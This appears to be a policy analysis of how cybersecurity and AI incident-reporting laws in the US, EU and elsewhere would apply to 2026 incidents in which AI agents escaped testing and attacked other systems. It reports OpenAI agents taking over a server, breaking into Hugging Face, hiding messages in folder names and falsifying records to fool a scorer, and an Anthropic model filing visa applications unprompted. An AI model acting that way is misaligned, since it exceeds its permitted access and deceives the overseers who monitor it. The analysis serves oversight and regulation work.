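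Under the SEC's definition, an event is a cybersecurity incident only if it endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. The SEC's rule will cover Anthropic if it sells shares to the public, as it is preparing to do. But if one of its models then broke into another company without endangering Anthropic's own systems, the four-day deadline would not apply, however bad the damage. Anthropic might still have to disclose the event under other securities rules, for instance if it faced large lawsuits.

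NIS2 comes closer because an incident can count as significant if it could cause considerable damage to other people or companies. India's list of reportable incidents explicitly includes attacks on AI systems, but an attack by an AI system would be covered only as an ordinary intrusion, which the victim would have to report.

Some definitions also assume that a person meant harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report within 24 hours of learning that a "malicious actor" is exploiting a flaw in their product. Its reporting duties were due to start in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's software. If the same thing happened now, a lawyer could argue that an agent trying to pass a test is not a malicious actor, although the maker and its other customers would need the warning just as much. Lawmakers could avoid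 this by referring to unauthorised exploitation, whoever or whatever is behind it.

The thresholds also fit AI badly. Most depend on disrupted services, financial loss or leaked data, so the takeover of OpenAI's server in early July would probably not have met them. A rule for AI developers would need to cover near misses and base its threshold on what the agents did and could access.

The timing rules transfer more easily. A developer could send a short warning within 24 hours of reasonably believing that its agents had broken their limits, and a full account a month later. It could often say more in that first message than a victim could, because it knows whose agents they are. The agency would most urgently need to know whether the agents are still running, and none of the victims' forms is designed to collect that information.

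A rule for developers would also make victims' reports more useful. If both companies had been required in July to report to the same agency within 72 hours, OpenAI's notice about its captured Artifactory server would have arrived by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face would have reported within days of detecting the attack. If its evidence had included the server's name, an official who read both reports the week they arrived could have matched them before the companies did so themselves on 20 July.

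## What must be reported under AI laws, and would they have caught the incidents of 2026?

Cybersecurity rules mostly require the victim to report, while AI laws put the duty on the developer, which is more likely to know whose agents are involved. Two such laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Neither law appears to have required Anthropic to report the 20 visa applications that one of its models filed.

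| Law | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Window and starting event | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
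| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Serious incidents" involving death, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness for companies that signed the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
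| EU AI Act, Article 73 (main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national market surveillance authority | The same as Article 55 | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | The same as Article 55 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also allows 72 hours for reporting. Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report these incidents.

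### One definition in three states

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in nine or ten months. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

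California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception does not count.

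A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

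Under these clauses, a developer that loses control of a model must report it even if the only injury is a broken wrist, but need not report a foreign intelligence service's theft of the same model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. According to Fischer and Presta, Illinois uses essentially the same definition, and no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

### What starts the clock in each state

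California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the statute's reporting section as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The section doesn't specify whether discovery means noticing the event or understanding that it qualifies. At OpenAI, those two moments could have been weeks apart.

New York is stricter. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Act doesn't specify which prevails. Reasonable belief normally comes first, and including it would be pointless if a developer could wait for a formal determination, so a cautious company should start counting from reasonable belief.

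When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states shorten the window to 24 hours, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But this rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and most of the definition requires that harm has already happened. Suppose an agent gets into a hospital's network and could switch off equipment, but hasn't yet hurt anyone. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the 24-hour rule might not apply. Any sensible developer would call the hospital and the police anyway, but legislators presumably meant the rule to cover such a case.

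Both states require a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An engineer could fill that in within an hour. Neither state requires the forms to cover whether the agents are still running or whose systems they entered. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but neither state requires it to.

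Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could use the same channel. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

New York will also require each large developer to name a main contact and two deputies to answer officials' questions. This reduces the risk of relying on one person, though the Act doesn't require any of the three to be available at night. In 2026 the state proposed a regulation to implement the Act. A regulation can improve the forms and procedures, but only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident, because it is in the statute.

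Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley, point out that New York's 72-hour window adds another state standard while the Trump administration wants a single federal law. Both states have prepared for this by allowing their offices to accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, although New York would still want a copy at the same time.

### Applying the state definition to Hugging Face

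California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the definition clearly supports them. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the routes to catastrophe the law describes, but there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

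The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury or damage. Agents at OpenAI hid messages in folder names, and some tried to falsify the record of their actions. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, since ExploitGym measures hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception.

However, the clause covers deception "against the frontier developer". According to METR, the agents that altered records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A lawyer could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, but a scorer is not obviously one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The behaviour would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the law contains no test for that. California's answer is therefore defensible, though a stricter official could have reached the opposite conclusion.

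California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can obtain far more information than a four-part form, but this one came more than two months after the attack.

#### Legislators had already written broader definitions

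Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

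New York's legislature passed a very similar definition in 2025. The 2026 amendment replaced the original text with a version much closer to California's.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the older wording much better. The agents did something that no user had requested, and hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company is reasonable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The takeover of OpenAI's own server in early July might also have qualified. The visa applications would probably still not have qualified, because incomplete forms do not seem to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

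Newsom's veto of SB 1047 isn't a strong argument against the bill's reporting clause. In his veto message, he mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. The bill would also have imposed much more demanding duties than reporting, such as requiring developers to be able to shut their models down fully.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident. The request partly serves OpenAI's own interests, since large companies can meet new duties more easily than their smaller rivals can. Still, it weakens the argument that broader reporting is unworkable, because it comes from the company that would have had to report.

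### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the clause and notes that the European Commission has published a reporting template.

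A serious incident is one in which an AI system malfunctions, or is otherwise involved in an incident, and this directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised these terms as vague. They are also broader than the American terms in important respects. They cover a single death even if nobody lost control of the model, and a breach of fundamental rights even if nobody was physically injured.

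The Act sets no number of days for these models. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, gives these limits for a first report:

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
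| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must update its report at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A company has more time to report a death than a break-in. A quick warning about a cyberattack or a failing power grid may prevent more harm, because the damage can spread to new victims within hours. It can also take longer to establish that a model contributed to somebody's death.

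The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that didn't sign is still legally required to report but can argue about how long "undue delay" is.

#### High-risk systems

Article 73 imposes a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess creditworthiness. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The fines are the same as for general-purpose models, according to Latham & Watkins.

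This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law, postponed the main rules for the largest group of high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for a related duty on users of these systems to assess their effect on fundamental rights. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it presumably cannot have much effect on these systems before then either.

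It would not have covered either incident anyway. The list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that help European officials decide on visa applications, but not agents that file applications or internal hacking tests.

### Was the break-in reportable in Europe?

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the Act's definition arguably does not cover even this break-in. Hennis (2026) also doubts that it does, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Whether the break-in was reportable depends on whether the harm counts and whether the Act covers the models involved.

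#### Does the harm count?

Nobody died. The attack caused no irreversible disruption, and Hugging Face probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure anyway. Downloading private code harms its owner, but the owner still had the code, so the download is hard to classify as "serious harm to property".

A better argument is based on fundamental rights. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. If those credentials identified people in Europe, using them without permission might have broken EU data protection law. A regulator would need to know whose credentials they were, and OpenAI might not have known that in the first days.

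The Commission's guidance treats serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code gives companies five days to report them. Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding, so a court could decide that it goes beyond the Act. But OpenAI had signed the Code, so it could not easily argue that a cyberattack by its own agents was outside the agreed categories.

#### Does the Act cover the models?

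The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this exclusion as a structural flaw, because the models that escaped in 2026 were being tested internally.

One of the models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already on the market, while the other was the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI therefore had to report the incident for at least one of the models, if the harm counted under the law and testing a released model doesn't bring it back under the research exclusion.

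If OpenAI had run the same test with the prototype alone, the duty would have been much weaker. The text therefore supports Herbosch's conclusion. Two break-ins could do the same damage, but whether the developer had to report them could depend on which models it happened to be testing.

There are three possible replies, but none fully closes the gap:

- The Act expects providers to evaluate their most capable models before release, so it would be strange to ignore an accident during that evaluation. This works for a model on its way to the market but not for a prototype that will never reach it.
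- A separate research exemption in the Act does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI believed that its agents were in a sandbox.
- The incidents could show that a developer had failed to assess the risks of its internal research, as people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, who relays this, adds that legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

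#### What the Commission has done

The duty to report already existed in July, but the AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. It is unclear whether the office can fine a company for something it did before then.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to general-purpose model providers as a group, more than 30 of them by Huxiu's count.

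OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies further requests. Uuk writes that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

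The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc. The EU has maintained that its existing rules are sufficient, but legal experts dispute this in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A formal case would be the first real test of the EU's claim.

The July notice gave the AI Office a reason to ask questions, whether or not OpenAI was required to submit it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, criticizes the EU for requiring neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. A company can therefore meet its duty to report without any other company learning how to prevent the same accident.

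### The visa applications fall outside every definition

The visa case is legally simpler. The State Department processed none of the forms, nobody died, and nothing suggests significant property damage. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Under the state laws, only the deception clause could apply. No public account describes the model deceiving Anthropic to get around a control. Even if it had, sham applications do not obviously show a greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

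The EU's definition doesn't cover this incident either. The model did not break into the website, so the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches does not fit, and the only known affected party was an American government department.

It may be reasonable to exclude such a minor incident from an urgent reporting duty. But the model had repeatedly submitted forms to a live government website, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for months. A similar failure on a tax or benefits website could have affected real people. Regulators would want to know about the pattern, though they would not need an urgent report of each form.

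### Would the deadlines have been early enough?

The table shows when OpenAI's first report would have been due if all these laws had been in force and had clearly covered control incidents. It uses two possible starting dates, 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over a company server, and 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face.

| Window | Clock starts 5 July | Clock starts 20 July |
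|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days for a cyberattack | 10 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. If the reporting deadlines had run from the server takeover, reports would have been due before the break-in in New York, Illinois and the EU, but not until nine days after it in California. If they had run from 20 July, every deadline would have fallen after OpenAI had told both Hugging Face and the public.

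The definition of an incident therefore matters more here than the reporting deadline. Even a 24-hour deadline can't produce an early report if the law doesn't count the takeover of the developer's own server as an incident. An early report would have prevented the break-in only if an official had read it within a day or two and persuaded OpenAI to keep its test switched off.

### What else the laws leave out

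#### Near misses

None of these laws has a general duty to report near misses. When an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, the attempt did not have to be reported because it had harmed nobody. The American deception clause comes closest to a near-miss rule, since it can apply before any harm occurs. It shows that legislators accept the principle of reporting before harm, but they applied it to only one kind of behaviour. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

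#### Models that have not been released

The American laws handle unreleased models better than EU law does. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and the reporting forms include a specific question about internal use. OpenAI's research prototype could therefore count as a frontier model if its training crossed the computing threshold. California and New York also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

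The main obstacle in the United States is the amount of harm required, and in the EU it is the status of the model. A rule that combined California's coverage of internal models with the Code's category for cyberattacks would clearly cover the July break-in.

A model still in its first training run is a harder case, because an agent could misbehave before training has used 10^26 calculations, when the model may not yet meet the American definition.

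#### Open models and smaller developers

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for relying on a threshold of training computing power. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. A small model with the right tools can therefore be dangerous even if its training used far less computing power than the threshold.

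Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens after somebody downloads it and may never learn of an incident it would have to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They also want the reporting criteria to be based on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting.

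That would bring in the people who hold the evidence but also affect far more organisations. Matias and Zhang note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. A two-person company that uses an agent to send invoices can hardly maintain an incident office. A narrower duty could apply only to businesses whose agents have access to other organisations' systems or can take dangerous physical actions.

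California currently encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, but not from the incident duties for models with systemic risk.

#### The victims

These laws require developers to report incidents to an official, but not to the organisation their agents attacked. New York's office may pass a report to other government bodies, and California's may pass one to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but neither has to contact the victim. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a victim could not get a copy through a records request.

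Confidentiality is sensible while a security flaw remains open, but these rules would have let OpenAI file a complete report on the July incident without warning Hugging Face. A short additional duty to warn identifiable victims would fix this without requiring the developer to publish anything.

### Would broader duties flood the offices?

The usual objection to broader reporting is that small public offices would receive more reports than they could read. The tens of thousands of mostly harmless incidents under investigation in September 2026 make this a serious concern. If companies sent 30,000 reports to a state office with five analysts, each able to review ten a day, the analysts would need 600 working days to read them all and could easily overlook an urgent one.

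Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present approach on different grounds, arguing that SB 53 leaves room for experiment by building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That argument was stronger before July 2026. Agents have since broken into real companies, so these risks are no longer hypothetical, but the law's threshold is too high for officials to learn about them from the reports it requires.

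In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They urge California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and say the state still has to decide how to sort incident reports. The first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If no breakout has met the definition, that summary could omit every well-known control incident of 2026 unless companies reported some voluntarily.

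A broader duty could treat serious and minor events differently. Developers could report within 72 hours when an agent enters an outside system without permission or takes control of one of the developer's own important systems. Based on the public record, this rule would have produced dozens of urgent reports across the industry in 2026, although further searches may find more cases. Failed escapes and minor cases such as the visa applications could be counted by type in the summaries that large developers already send every three months.

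Such a rule would have required an urgent report about the server takeover of 5 July. The failed attempt of 8 May would have appeared in a summary some weeks later, possibly too late to influence the July test. An office would still need staff who could recognise an important pattern in the summaries. It would also need a standard way to describe incidents so that staff could compare companies, and Matias and Zhang note that no such standard exists yet.

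## Whom does a developer call in government, and in what order?

A developer may need to tell several government offices about a serious AI incident, but no law or official plan specifies which to call first. After warning the victims, a US developer would do best to call the cyber agency of each country with victims, then the White House's AI task force, and then the regulators. This order starts with the offices that can limit the harm and have staff on duty at night.

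| Contact | What it can do in the first hours | Must the developer call? | Answers at any hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US cyber defence) | Help victims, warn others, alert foreign cyber agencies | No | Yes |
| FBI | Investigate, and have evidence preserved abroad | No | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Bring US agencies together | The White House demands it but has stated no penalty | No number announced |
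| NSA and NIST | Help explain an attack or a model's behaviour | No | No public night line known |
| California and New York reporting offices | Receive the report | Yes, for "critical safety incidents" (New York from 2027) | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Question the developer | Yes, for serious incidents | No public night line known |
| National cyber teams in the EU, such as France's CERT-FR | Help victims, warn others | No, but many victims must | Yes |
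| UK AI Security Institute | Help explain a model's behaviour | No | No public night line known |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre and police | Help victims of an attack | No | Yes, at least through the police |

### The White House's demand

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also issued an executive order, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

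On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

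The White House task force's first public act followed Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic contacted the task force on 9 October, after telling the Philadelphia police about the false tip and the State Department about the visa applications. It was sensible to tell the affected parties before the White House.

The task force's leaders replied the same day in a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full. The leaders called notification and remediation "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They said developers must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and prevent a repeat. They also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the organisations involved and the public.

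The statement would be of little use to someone responding to an incident at night. It doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or give a phone number, and Curi and colleagues note that it leaves the penalties unclear. Its legal basis is also weak. The leaders cite a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the September accord, which is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

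Developers still have reasons to comply. The Information reports in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* that Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. The threat is credible because the government used an export order to take Fable 5 offline in June. But a company can't tell in advance whether a late report would bring an angry phone call or the loss of its main product. It also doesn't know which events it must report, so it might send the task force anything from everything to almost nothing, depending on how cautious it is.

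#### The process Emil Michael is designing

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The window closes on 12 February 2027.

Michael has been assigned to build the reporting system for developers. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues. The three named categories mostly suggest people attacking models. The visa applications that prompted the demand were none of these, so whether developers would report a similar incident depends on what Michael includes under "other issues". The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

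Clayton said that the members had set up three subcommittees, including one for incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to an administration statement cited in a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

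Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that the administration is developing shared standards with the accord's original signers, and that more companies may join later. Emergent is a software vendor and dates the meeting two days later than Reuters does, so its account needs confirmation. If the account is right, the standards may at first suit a few large companies better than the smaller developers and cloud providers that also hold evidence.

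The administration does not appear to have published a form, deadline or contact for reporting incidents by early December. A developer with an incident that month would have had to call task force members on whatever numbers its executives already had. That may work for Anthropic or OpenAI, but a start-up is unlikely to have direct numbers for members such as the director of national intelligence.

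### The older route through CISA

The United States already had a voluntary way to report some AI incidents. In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which came out of two practice exercises with AI companies and other agencies in 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. A company sends CISA what it knows, using a checklist that covers what happened, how the company noticed, which systems are affected and what it has done so far.
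2. The company marks how widely CISA may share the information, using the colour labels that cyber teams use worldwide.
3. CISA analyses the report, combines it with others and works with partners on a response.
4. CISA warns the organisations that may be at risk, if necessary without naming the company that reported.

This is close to what a developer needs in the first hours, and CISA takes urgent reports day and night. The playbook's main weakness is that it treats the AI system as the target, for example of model theft or data tampering, and offers less help when the AI system is the intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI could have used the checklist to report the takeover of its own server, but the checklist would not have prompted anyone to check whether the agents were now inside another company's systems.

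The playbook also relies on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

CISA's place in the new arrangements is uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the agency had been left out of public discussions of the task force, and that experts thought the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without it. The concern is reasonable because a power company under attack already reports to CISA. If developers report only to the task force, the developer's and the power company's reports of the same incident will go to different offices.

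CISA still has some role. The day after the task force's first meeting, CISA, NIST and NSA jointly published the ten practices for control incidents. But that doesn't give CISA a copy of the reports that developers send to the White House.

#### NSA, NIST and the FBI

NSA and NIST are better called second than first, because neither organisation's main job is to help a hospital or a power company remove an intruder. NSA can compare an attack with the methods of foreign intelligence services, which matters while nobody knows whether a person is directing the agents. NIST houses the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, whose staff may know from earlier tests how a particular model behaves.

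The FBI has contact with victims and runs a cyber watch centre around the clock. Hugging Face had already reported the July break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. A developer that suspects its own AI agents of a break-in should call the FBI early, because investigators may be looking for a criminal when an AI agent was responsible.

The White House announced another group on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a formal way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about security vulnerabilities. The group could build useful relationships, but sharing that information is a different task from taking emergency calls.

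### Contacts in Europe and Britain

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. It has no known night line, but it is a regulator and has no team that can secure a victim's network. A written report the next morning is therefore usually enough, if somebody has already called the people who can help the victims.

Those people work in national cyber teams. The EU's NIS2 directive requires every member state to have at least one such team and to staff it so that its services are always available. CERT-FR, at the French cyber agency ANSSI, answers the phone 24 hours a day. A US developer has no general duty to call CERT-FR, but the team can reach a French hospital's security staff in their own language and already knows many of them.

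In Britain, too, different organisations hold the expertise and the emergency role. The AI Security Institute has tested leading models and discovered some of their unwanted actions, so it can help a developer interpret strange behaviour. The National Cyber Security Centre helps with nationally significant attacks, and the police run a 24-hour line for organisations under attack. British law does not appear to require a developer to tell any of them about a control incident as such.

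For other countries, a developer can start with the member directory of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The directory includes many national teams, and the developer could copy the entries for its main markets into its contact list in an afternoon.

### Channels between governments

An agent can enter systems in several countries within minutes, but no international system is specifically for reporting AI incidents. National cyber agencies often share warnings informally, which can be fast but depends on which agencies trust each other and on somebody realising that another country is involved.

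Police have a more formal channel under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, which requires each member country to name a contact who is available around the clock. The United States, France and Britain are all members. One country's contact can ask another's to preserve computer data immediately, before a cloud machine deletes it. However, the network exists for criminal investigations, and an agent that nobody instructed may not have committed a crime in the ordinary sense. This is unlikely to stop the police in the first hours, when they will see only an unknown intruder, but it could become an obstacle once the developer has explained what happened.

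Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines. France, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the US government, China, Google and Meta did not. An alert from the French government to the US government would therefore still depend on relationships that predate the call.

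Governments have gone further for nuclear accidents. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could affect them across a border, and to keep a contact point available at all times. Governments could set up a similar list of contacts for AI incidents cheaply and without first agreeing on how to regulate AI. Deciding which incidents are serious enough to report would be harder, because AI incidents have no equivalent of a radiation reading.

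### An invented example: one agent, two countries

The following example is invented. It uses the rules as they stood in early December 2026, and all times are New York time, six hours behind Paris.

At 02:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, an AI agent that a large US developer runs on rented cloud computers breaks into the computer systems of a French hospital and a New York electricity company, without anyone having told it to. It reads patient records at the hospital and disrupts a monitoring system in the electricity company's control room.

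At 09:00 on Wednesday, security tools raise alerts at all three organisations. The hospital and the power company can tell at once that the intrusion is serious, but not who is behind it. The hospital takes its appointment system offline. The developer sees only that one of its agents has been sending traffic to unfamiliar addresses. At 15:00 on Thursday, the developer confirms that the agent broke into the hospital and the power company. Nobody is hurt and the power stays on.

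Assume that both victims are covered by the usual rules for their sectors, that French law follows NIS2's standard deadlines, and that the developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. These are the main reports due:

| Due | Who reports to whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Immediately", from an unspecified moment | Developer to the Super Intelligence Force | White House statement |
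| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | Power company to CISA, the Department of Energy and the power industry's information-sharing centre | 1 hour after finding the incident reportable |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Hospital to the French cyber team | NIS2 early warning, 24 hours after awareness |
| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | Hospital to the French cyber team | NIS2 fuller notice, 72 hours after awareness |
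| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | Hospital to the French data protection authority | GDPR, 72 hours after awareness |
| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | Power company to CISA | CIRCIA, if in force by then, 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Monday 8 or Tuesday 9 March | Developer to the EU AI Office | Code of Practice, 5 days for a cyberattack, counted from the alert or the confirmation |
| Tuesday 6 April | Hospital to the French cyber team | NIS2 final report, a month after the fuller notice |

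The power company has the shortest deadline and must report 29 hours before the developer confirms the cause. The hospital's early warning is due six hours before that confirmation. Both can describe the damage, but neither can say which agent caused it, what else the agent can reach or how to switch it off. The developer has much of that information in its logs from the start, yet its first deadline with a set date falls five or six days after the power company's.

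None of the deadlines in the table requires the developer or the cloud provider to tell the hospital or the power company anything. Only the White House demands that the developer be open with them, and it has stated no penalty for failing to do so.

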